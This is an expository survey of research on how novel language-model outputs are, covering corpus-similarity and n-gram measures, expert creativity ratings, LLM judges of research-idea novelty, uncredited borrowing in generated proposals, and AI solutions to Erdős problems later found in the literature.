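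They applied this idea to SmolLM and SmolLM2, small open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They cut the training corpora into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and retrieved the 100 chunks whose embeddings were closest to each output's. They then divided the output and the retrieved chunks into shorter pieces, used a second model to compare these token by token, and took the highest similarity as the raw score.

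The last step is to calibrate the scores, which is unrelated to calibrated confidence. Even human text that is certainly absent from the corpus resembles something in it, and the resemblance varies with length and subject. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each raw score by the median score of comparable human text of the same length. For example, an output with a raw similarity of 0.72 has a calibrated score of 1.2 if the human median is 0.60. A score above 1 means the output is closer to the corpus than typical new human writing, and a score below 1 means it is farther away.

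Davydov and colleagues report that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had suggested. Text written without a prompt was closer to the corpus than continuations of human documents at every length from 50 to 500 tokens, although the resemblance generally weakened with length. But finding a similar passage in the corpus doesn't show that the model used it. The earlier studies also counted identical wording, so their lengths aren't directly comparable with these.

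Novelty also depended on the task. Correct solutions to school math problems stayed fairly close to the corpus, probably because there are few ways to write them. Rewritten texts and answers to questions about common misconceptions were more novel. But each score is relative to human text for the same task, so part of the difference may come from the human references. When the researchers used other approved answers as the reference for the misconception questions, the scale of the scores changed and two of the models swapped places in the ranking.

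The third finding is that instruction tuning increases novelty. The larger SmolLM2 base model, when asked what happens if you swallow gum, replied that it is not harmful, and this answer had a calibrated score of 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned of a blockage in the digestive system, and its answer scored 0.51. The study counted both answers as correct, but the blockage answer, the more "novel" of the two, is further from the reference answer, which says that gum passes through the digestive system.

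Some of the increase also comes from text the researchers didn't search. For example, a tuned model that declines to discuss its family because it is an AI may be repeating its instruction data, which the indexed corpus didn't include. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Nonsense can also score as novel, because it is unlike anything in the corpus. Davydov and colleagues included only correct answers in the task comparisons. For unprompted text, they removed incoherent passages by hand from samples of 50 per model, and the trends stayed the same. They also asked one person to pick the more novel answer in each of 149 pairs, and the person agreed with the score on 83% of them. Each pair contained one answer from a base model and one from its tuned version, so the agreement may partly reflect a difference in length or style.

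### Expert judgments of creativity

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely. Fifty passages came from the *New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote 25 each on the same subjects. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five each for a smaller follow-up. The writers gave 8,618 ratings of 2,783 expressions. An expression counted as creative if a writer judged that it made sense by itself, fitted its context and was novel.

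To measure n-gram novelty, Saakyan and colleagues took each word in a text, found the longest run of words immediately before it that also occurs in the corpus, and calculated how often the word follows that run there. Expressions whose words rarely follow those runs got high scores. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the score nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative (odds ratio 1.96).

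However, 91% of the judgments on the most novel quarter of the expressions were not "creative". This figure is high partly because creative expressions were rare. The writers called an expression novel in only about 7% of the ratings. If 7% of a set is creative, 72% of the top quarter will be uncreative even when a measure ranks every creative expression at the top.

About 25% of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. Only 8% were in the lowest quarter for novelty, compared with the roughly 25% expected if novelty and creativity were unrelated. N-gram novelty is therefore related to creativity, but it misses some good writing. For example, one writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here" for conveying emotional distance, though it consists of very common phrases.

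Phrases with high n-gram novelty didn't always fit their context. One example, according to a writer, was GPT-5's description of someone speaking in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". In OLMo-2's passages, the odds that an expression fitted its context were about 38% lower with each additional standard deviation of n-gram novelty. There was no such effect in the human passages. A human author usually departs from common wording for a reason, while a model may do so because it sampled an unlikely token. The odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors.

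### Combining originality and quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, include quality in the measure itself. Let $o$ be the share of a text's n-grams that are absent from the training data, and $q$ its quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o + q}$$

Suppose half of a poem's five-word sequences do not appear in the training corpus and its quality is 0.75. Its novelty is the harmonic mean of these two numbers, $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6$. A perfect poem copied from the corpus scores 0, and so does completely original nonsense. An ordinary average would give each 0.5.

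The researchers tested OLMo and Pythia models on children's stories, lines of poetry, and practical problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects. GPT-4o rated quality, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62. The base models usually scored below the human reference texts. The instruction-tuned OLMo model scored above the references on poetry, with 0.59 against 0.36 for five-word sequences, but below them on the practical problems, with 0.56 against 0.73.

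Larger models generally scored higher, mostly because their quality improved. This is compatible with Merrill and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models repeat more of their training data, because they didn't measure quality. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, increased originality but eventually lowered quality so much that the combined score fell.

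Padmakumar and colleagues also searched OLMo's instruction data, so their results help check the third SmolLM finding. The tuned OLMo model still had a higher share of new five-word sequences than its base model on all three tasks (71% versus 41% on poetry). Unsearched instruction data therefore can't explain the whole effect, at least for exact wording in this one pair of models.

The harmonic mean gives original nonsense a low score, but it doesn't correct for creative expressions that n-grams miss. A line made of common phrases has low measured originality, so its combined score will be low however good the line is.

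### Whether surprisal can replace the search

A model's own surprisal would be a convenient substitute for all these measures because it requires no corpus. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compared surprisal with human novelty ratings of 15,155 metaphorical words in real texts. For example, "arrested" is a fairly novel metaphor in "the arrested water shone and danced", while "attack" is conventional in "attack an argument".

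Word rarity was the best predictor of judged novelty. The correlation was 0.66 for rarity in general English and 0.63 for rarity in Pythia's training data. Surprisal did worse in all eight Pythia models and became less predictive as the models grew.

Pythia's developers saved the models at many points in training, so Momen and Zarrieß could track the smallest, a 70-million-parameter model, as it trained. The correlation between its surprisal and judged novelty peaked at 0.62 after 128 training steps, when the model had seen less than 0.1% of its training data, then fell to about 0.45. At the peak, surprisal correlated at 0.95 with how rare the words were in the training text seen so far.

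Splitting surprisal into two parts shows why. For a word $w$ in context $c$,

$$-\log_2 p(w \mid c) = -\log_2 p(w) - \log_2 \frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w)}$$

The first term is the word's rarity, and the second reflects how much the context changes the word's probability. Early in training, a model has learned which words are common but little about how they depend on context, so the ratio is close to 1 and surprisal is almost the same as rarity. As the model learns to use context, surprisal and rarity become less similar.

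Suppose "walked" makes up one word in 10,000 overall but has a probability of only one in 200,000 after "the water". "Scuppered" makes up one word in five million but has a probability of one in 20,000 after "the plan was". Scored by overall frequency, "scuppered" seems more novel, at 22.3 bits to 13.3 for "walked", although "the plan was scuppered" is a conventional metaphor and "the water walked" is not. Scored by surprisal in context, "walked" is higher, at 17.6 bits to 14.3. A model that has learned only word frequencies would rank this pair in the wrong order, but it could still match human novelty ratings well if most words that people rate as novel are rare.

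The high correlation early in training is therefore poor evidence that surprisal detects unusual meanings. A better test uses each word in one conventional and one novel metaphor, so that the word's rarity can't help tell them apart. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* with 104 words from an earlier psychology experiment. These are the AUROCs for telling novel metaphors from conventional ones by surprisal.

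| Model | Metaphors in real texts | Same word in both metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2, largest | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the words held constant, larger models did better, which is good evidence for a partial signal. But that signal may reflect oddness more than novelty. Momen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the model BERT assigned lower probabilities to novel metaphors than to conventional ones, but the novel metaphors were hard to distinguish from nonsense.

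These ratings measure whether readers find a metaphor fresh, which differs from corpus novelty. Merrill and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the latter. For sequences of more than ten tokens whose beginnings occurred in the training data, the largest Pythia model's average surprisal on the last token was about half as high when the complete sequence also occurred there. They acknowledge that such sequences may also be easier to complete for other reasons, such as being stock phrases.

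McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2 put 1.9% of the words it coined in quotation marks, compared with 0.15% of all its words. The figures for human writing were similar, at 1.6% and 0.16%. GPT-2 may therefore have some internal indication that a word is new, as the researchers suggest. But they compared coined words with all words, not with rare words from the training data, so GPT-2 may be responding to a word's rarity rather than its absence from that data.

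Researchers can also ask a model to point out novel expressions. Saakyan and colleagues scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's choices that the writers had also marked and the share of the writers' choices that the model found. GPT-5 scored 0.41, compared with 0.10 for random choices. It could therefore predict to some extent what readers would find novel, but the test didn't measure whether an expression was in GPT-5's training data.

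### What a corpus search leaves out

Most leading models' training data is not public. Without access to it, Saakyan and colleagues could only estimate n-gram novelty for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. Substituting another corpus may reverse a result. Padmakumar and colleagues found that further training made OLMo's output more original, while an earlier study of other models found the opposite. They suggest that the earlier study may have differed because it searched a large collection of web text instead of the models' own training data.

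Even with an open corpus, a search can miss an idea expressed in other words. Embeddings help with paraphrases of a sentence, but a result about networks can also appear as a result about matrices, with different symbols and little shared vocabulary. If the matrix version isn't among the 100 closest chunks, the later steps never examine it. A search can also match passages that differ in meaning. Changing "after the flood" to "before the flood" reverses the order of events but may barely move the embedding.

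Text that borrows from several sources is also difficult to score. If a model applies the method of one paper to the problem of another, comparing short passages with the corpus may identify both papers, while comparing the whole text finds no close match. Both results are correct, but neither shows whether anyone had thought of that combination before.

The training corpus does not contain everything people know. A model that rediscovers a result from an undigitized journal, or from work published after its training cutoff, will appear original by any measure that compares its output with the corpus. To establish that an idea is new to the world, someone has to search the wider literature and recognize when two differently worded arguments make the same point. For a research idea, this usually takes an expert in the field.

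## Language models as judges of whether a research idea is new

Experts' time is scarce, so developers of systems that generate research ideas often use a language model to judge how novel the ideas are. The systems use these judgments to choose which ideas to keep, and researchers use them to compare systems. If models had a reliable sense of novelty, their judgments should reflect it.

A language model could use two abilities to judge whether an idea is new. It could compare anyone's idea with literature that it recalls from training or finds in its prompt. If it produced the idea itself, it might also detect whether it was repeating a source from its training data or writing something that no source contained. A model could have one ability without the other, and nearly all the experiments test the first.

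### Novelty labels from peer reviews

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, took their test ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They had Claude Opus 4.6 extract the passages where reviewers called a contribution original or unoriginal. A person who checked 50 of these passages agreed with the model's classification of 47.

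A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. Less novel papers met the opposite conditions, including rejection and an average rating in the bottom tenth. This produced 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas. The judges saw only the abstracts, without experimental results.

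A third set contained 154 ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area and wrote each idea in a single pass. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that all of these were less novel than the top-rated papers. A professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing their sources chose the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong. This makes the assumption plausible, though only one person checked it, on a fifth of the pairs.

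All six judges had training cutoffs before the submission deadline, so they had to compare the ideas with older literature recalled from training. They either decided whether a single idea was novel or chose the more novel of two ideas from the same area. Each judge answered three times for each ordering of a pair, because the order can influence the choice. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly, with three-three ties counted as failures.

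| Judge | Two human ideas, reference prompt | Human and generated idea, reference prompt | Human and generated idea, prompt mentions reviewers | Human and generated idea, reviewers not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
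| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The reference prompt defines novelty and warns judges not to count haphazard combinations of known methods as novel. With this prompt, all six judges did far better than chance on human ideas. These pairs were easy, though, because the two ideas in each came from opposite ends of the ratings. The novel papers were also rated higher overall, so a judge could often have chosen correctly by general quality. On pairs with a generated idea, Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 39.6% of the time and tied on 35.1%. With half credit for ties, it scored 57.1%, so it did no worse than guessing.

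On single ideas, the judges' macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel") ranged from 60.7 to 80.5 for human ideas and from 64.5 to 88.9 when the less novel ideas were generated. Guessing would score about 50.

### One sentence in the prompt

The last two columns of the table come from two short prompts. One told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. The other asked only which idea was novel. When the prompt didn't mention reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 points lower, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the 154 pairs. Some of these changes involved ties, but at least 66 verdicts went from right to wrong. With half credit for ties, GPT-5.4 scored 45.8% on this prompt, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

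The mention of reviewers may have helped the judges identify the real conference paper rather than the more novel idea. That would explain why Opus 4.6 got every pair right, and why the mention made so little difference on pairs of human ideas, where GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% with both this prompt and the reference prompt, counting ties as half. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in one format to remove differences in style, and the large shifts remained. But the judges could still have recognized generated ideas by their content.

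A judge that looks steadier than another on human ideas can be less steady on generated ones. On human pairs, switching between the two short prompts changed Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points, largely because it declared more ties under one of them, and GPT-5.4's by about 7.

An accuracy figure for one prompt doesn't show whether another reasonable prompt would produce the same verdicts. Suppose two prompts each give the right answer on 80 of 100 pairs. They could agree on all 100 pairs or disagree on as many as 40. Disagreement also sets a minimum on the errors, even if nobody knows the right answers. Whenever two verdicts on the same pair differ, at least one is wrong. If they differ on a share $d$ of the pairs, the error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ therefore satisfy

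$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

For GPT-5.4, $d$ was 0.558, so the average error rate of the two prompts was at least 27.9%, whether or not the labels were right. Andrews and Sarkar's test for inconsistent forecasts also doesn't need the outcomes.

This matters when researchers compare two idea generators, because they usually have no correct answers to check the judge against. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing the prompt changed between 13.0% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas beat Sonnet 4.5's in 38.3% of pairs under the reference prompt but in 66.9% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers. A researcher who tried only one prompt would not know how much the result depended on it.

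### Related papers and extra reasoning

Poor recall of the relevant literature seems to explain at most part of the judges' poor performance. When Sternlicht and colleagues added five abstracts of related papers to the prompt, accuracy on pairs rose by at most 16 points, and only for some judges. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, had unlimited web search but reached a macro-F1 of 78 on single ideas, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts.

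The related papers sometimes misled the judge. One human idea combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 classified the combination as new, as the reviewers had. With abstracts that described each part separately, it judged the idea to be a direct combination of existing ingredients. The abstracts had the opposite effect on a generated proposal to learn about taste and smell from images, text and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first rejected the proposal as a broad mixture of known components, then classified it as novel after seeing five abstracts, none of which contained the whole proposal.

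Both ideas were recombinations, and five abstracts have the same limits here as a corpus search.

### Generated questions that experts liked less

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested judges on research questions, which don't yet specify a method, in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer-science papers. For each one, six models read the background papers and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, for non-obviousness and for how well they addressed a gap in the literature. Like Sternlicht's experiment, this one tests knowledge of the literature.

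Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question in each set of five as more original, on average, than the authors' questions. The average scores were 2.67 and 1.90 from Gemini, and 2.91 and 2.17 from DeepSeek. When the judges scored all the questions side by side, the share of cases in which both rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' rose from 27.2% to 49.1%.

Two experts then compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They rated only non-obviousness.

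| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Part of this contrast comes from how the judges' preferences were calculated. GPT-5.5 had five chances to get a high score, while the authors had one. A judge that scored all six questions at random, without ties, would prefer one of GPT-5.5's 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore weak evidence of a bias towards generated text.

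The experts are also an imperfect standard. They agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but given their overall preferences, they would have agreed in about 49% by chance. The second expert's margin, 28 cases to 19, could easily be due to chance. The first expert's preference is much clearer, and neither expert favored the generated questions as strongly as the judges did.

The experts found many generated questions too narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini rate how much each question depended on a single source, from 0 to 3 (most dependent). GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. Gemini could therefore detect the weakness when prompted to rate it, but it had still given GPT-5.5's questions high novelty scores.

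Measuring text similarity did not reveal the weakness. The authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated ones were, so a score based on distance would have favoured the generated questions. That is a problem for hybrid methods such as the one in *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which takes 70% of an idea's novelty score from its similarity to retrieved papers and 30% from a model's own estimate.

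Another way to check a model's novelty ratings is to compare them with later research. HindSight, a study cited in *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found that ideas a model rated as more novel were less likely to match later work. This could mean that the ratings were poor, but a truly original idea might also fail to match later work because nobody else pursued it.

### Judges that avoid extreme scores

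*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark built from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), based on the reviewers' novelty ratings. The model judging an idea also receives an average of 25 abstracts of related work, so the test depends less on what the model remembers of the literature.

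*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six commercial models on this task. Most scores were 3 or 4, and five of the six models never correctly assigned a 1 or a 5. Macro-F1, averaged here over the five possible scores, ranged from 15.1 to 17.1, lower than the score of about 18.5 that random choice would give on the same ideas.

Macro-F1 gives rare scores as much weight as common ones, so judges that avoid the extremes do worse on it. The models' scores differ from the reviewers' by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, but a judge that answered 3 every time would be off by only 0.86. A judge can therefore have a small average error and still fail almost completely to tell the cases apart, as can a model that always reports the same confidence.

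A tendency towards middling scores is consistent with the high ratings in RQ-Bench. A judge that gives nearly everything a 3 or 4 overrates ideas that deserve a 1 and underrates those that deserve a 5. If most generated ideas are unoriginal, this alone inflates their scores. The non-obviousness scores in RQ-Bench fit this pattern. Gemini almost always gave GPT-5.5's best questions a 2 out of 3.

The habit can't account for all the high ratings, however, because the same questions averaged 2.98 out of 3 for addressing a gap. Judges evidently use the top of a scale for some qualities. The two biases can coexist, but no single correction would remove both. Lowering every score by a point would make the ratings of unoriginal ideas more accurate and those of the best ideas less accurate.

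Schopf and colleagues argue that models encode more information about novelty than their scores reflect. They trained probes to predict the reviewers' score from the activations of nine open models at the end of their reasoning. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 20.0 to 25.2, an average relative improvement of 22.3% over the best competing method for each model.

All nine results are above the 18.5 for random choice, so the activations probably contain a small amount of information about the reviewers' scores. For the smallest Gemma model, a probe at the first token of the reasoning scored 22.7, nearly as high as the 24.4 at the end, so the probe may rely partly on an idea's topic or wording. The ideas are also old enough for the models to have seen the papers, and perhaps the reviews, in training.

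### Ratings before and after the work

Human experts' ratings of an idea can also change once someone has tried it. In an earlier study, Si and colleagues found that experts rated ideas generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the comparison was uneven, because the system sampled and filtered many ideas while each person contributed one.

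In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from that study to carry out. Language models had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed and rated from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

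| Rating | Generated ideas, before | Generated ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

All four ratings fell significantly more for the generated ideas than for the human ones. Afterwards the generated ideas scored lower on average, but with only 43 projects, none of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. The generated ideas therefore lost their apparent advantage, but the experiment did not show that the human ideas were better.

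The fall in the AI ideas' novelty ratings is the most surprising result, because carrying out an idea can't change whether someone had it before. The researchers who carried out the ideas could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Stricter reviewers or newer competing papers should have lowered the human ideas' novelty ratings too, but those fell by only 0.01. The later reviewers probably understood each method better. Selection may also have contributed, since ideas chosen for looking good on paper are more likely to get lower ratings later.

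People did all the rating in this study, so it doesn't test either of the two abilities in models. It matters here because model judges are often evaluated against experts' first impressions. The ideas all came from an old model and concerned ways of prompting language models, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems.

### Looking for uncredited sources

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that generated research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals produced with Si and colleagues' code, four examples from the earlier study, and ten papers written by a system called The AI Scientist.

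The experts found that 18 of the 50 documents (36%) either matched an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed a significant part of their method from two or three papers. The source papers' authors confirmed this for 12 documents (24% of the 50). One of Si's examples proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was the "weighted adjacency matrix" under another name, from *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. The reviewers in the original study hadn't noticed. Mathematicians face a similar problem when a correct AI solution turns out to be in the literature already.

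Experts who expect plagiarism may overestimate it, and the source authors substantially lowered the scores in four cases. The study included no human proposals, so it can't show whether the same scrutiny would find less borrowing in them. But the confirmed matches are hard to dismiss, and they show how much a novelty rating depends on whether the reader looks for a source.

The system that generated the proposals had searched for similar papers and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare them with the proposals, but this automatic check removed only about 1% of the proposals. Every document that the experts gave the highest similarity score had passed such a check.

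### Recognizing the source of one's own output

Another of Gupta and Pruthi's experiments comes closest to testing whether a model can identify where its own text came from. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and then measured how often two models detected the copying.

| What the model could use | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 89.0% | 88.8% |
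| A literature search | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| Only its own memory | 32.7% | 1.3% |

Both models usually recognized a copy when they could see the original, so finding the source was the harder part. GPT-4o did far better than Claude when working from memory, and Gupta and Pruthi suggest this is because GPT-4o had written the copies.

This is a hint, but other explanations are possible. GPT-4o may have known the source papers better or been more willing to label a text plagiarized. All the test documents were copies, so the results don't show how often either model would wrongly label an original proposal as plagiarized. GPT-4o also had each source in its prompt when it wrote the copies. Recognizing such a copy later is different from recognizing, while writing, that an idea comes from the training data.

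In a similar case from Sternlicht's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged ideas it had written. It was the least accurate of the six judges on those pairs, and its accuracy fell the most when generated ideas replaced the less novel human ones. But it was already the weakest judge on human ideas, and nobody asked it where the generated ideas came from.

A direct test would need a model with a public training corpus. Researchers would have the model write proposals and estimate how likely each one is to repeat a source, and they would record its activations. Only then would they search the corpus for sources and have experts check the matches. They would use AUROC to measure how well the estimates, and a probe of the activations, predicted the confirmed matches. A second model would make the same predictions from the finished proposals alone. If it did just as well, the first model's estimates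 would be evidence that it knows the literature, but not that it has special access to where its own ideas came from.

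## Erdős problems: correct AI solutions that were already in the literature

A mathematical proof is easier to grade than a research idea, because specialists can usually agree on whether it is correct. It can be much harder to establish that nobody has proved the same thing before. Since late 2025, AI systems have correctly solved many problems on a public list of open questions, and mathematicians have then searched for earlier solutions, which shows how often the systems' correct solutions were already known.

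### What "open" means on the Erdős list

Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 mathematical papers and left unsolved problems scattered across many sources. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects the problems and marks each as open or solved. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported that 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were open on 31 October 2025.

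Bloom has explained that the label "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, as Ha (2025) reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar rule of thumb, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. Neither definition requires experts to agree that the problem is unsolved.

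Such searches can miss solutions for years. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample that settles Problem 707, decades before Erdős posed the problem. The answer to Problem 333 follows almost immediately from a theorem in a 1977 paper by Erdős and D. J. Newman. That paper also predates the question.

### Ten solutions that GPT-5 had looked up

In October 2025 Sellke wrote on social media that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts. "Found" can mean looked up or worked out, and The Decoder noted that Weil's wording suggested that GPT-5 had produced the proofs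 itself.

Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers Bloom hadn't known about that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

Sawhney and Sellke's chapter describes the achievement more accurately, as finding published solutions to ten problems and published partial progress on ten more. This was useful because mathematicians had spent time on listed problems that someone had already solved. GPT-5 had returned references, and a person made the claim that the results were new, so the episode isn't evidence that GPT-5 mistook old results for new ones.

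### Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia is based on the Gemini Deep Think model, and it writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, checks them and revises them. Its checking step marked 212 answers as potentially correct, and a team of mathematicians graded them.

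| Stage | Number | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | – |
| Answers with a definite grade | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The other 12 answers were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

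Passing the check was weak evidence of correctness, since more than two-thirds of the graded answers were fundamentally flawed. The check produced a verdict instead of a probability, so these figures don't measure calibration. They also don't show how many correct answers the check rejected, because the team did not grade the other 488.

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers did not answer the intended question. Many problems use terms with several accepted meanings, and Aletheia had not received the conventions explained on Bloom's site. It often chose a reading that made the problem trivial. In other cases, the listed problem contained a mistake. The wording of Problem 75, for example, came directly from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated his question.

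Feng and colleagues sorted the remaining 13 answers into four categories.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first known correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Gave the first known solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Gave a correct solution, but people later found an earlier one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
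| Literature identification | Found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Only the four answers in the first two categories count as new. The team's experts judged that none of them would make a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of student exercises. The solution to Problem 652 applies a published theorem almost directly.

Problem 654 asks whether, among any $n$ points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have close to $n$ different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by placing half the points on each axis, in pairs symmetric about the origin. A point on either axis is equally far from the two points of each pair on the other axis, so those $n/2$ points give only $n/4$ distances. The points on its own axis add fewer than $n/2$, so the total is below $3n/4$. But Erdős had elsewhere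 asked a version that also forbids three points on a line. Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong, so Feng and colleagues count the solution as partial.

The most substantial of the four is Problem 1051. It asks whether the sum of all the terms $1/(a_n a_{n+1})$ must be irrational when $a_1, a_2, \dots$ is an increasing sequence of positive whole numbers that grows at least about as fast as $c^{2^n}$ for some $c > 1$. Aletheia proved that it must. Suppose the sum were a fraction with denominator $q$, and let $P_n = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n$. Multiplying the tail of the sum, from term $n$ onwards, by $qP_n$ gives a positive whole number, so the tail is at least $1/(qP_n)$. Assuming the sum is rational also forces the sequence to grow regularly, roughly like $L^{2^n}$ for some $L > 1$. Then $P_n$ grows roughly like $L^{2 \cdot 2^n}$, while the tail shrinks roughly like $L^{-3 \cdot 2^n}$. The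 tail therefore eventually falls below $1/(qP_n)$, which is a contradiction.

Feng and colleagues found no earlier argument that seemed to have directly inspired this proof, although focusing on the tail of a series is a classical idea. Human mathematicians, Aletheia and another Gemini system later generalized the result in a research paper.

### From nine new solutions to four

The team once counted nine apparently new solutions. That number fell as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and the first public version of the paper claimed five. On 5 February 2026 the team reduced the count to four, after the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia's solution to Problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted on the page for a related problem.

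Feng and colleagues state that every decrease in their count came from establishing what was already in the literature, and none from mathematical errors. Searching for earlier solutions and working out the intended meaning of each problem took longer than checking the proofs. They describe the count as at best an upper bound on novelty, and find it plausible that people had already discovered even the remaining results but thought them too minor to publish.

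Later work can repeat outdated counts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, still gives five new solutions and eight from the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the corrected figure of four new solutions.

The share of old solutions is high probably because a problem that someone solved in passing tends to be easier than one that has resisted serious attempts. Suppose 70 of 700 listed problems have an unnoticed published solution, and a system can solve 10% of those but only 1% of the other 630. It would produce about seven old solutions and six new ones, so more than half of its correct answers would be old even though only a tenth of the problems had a published solution.

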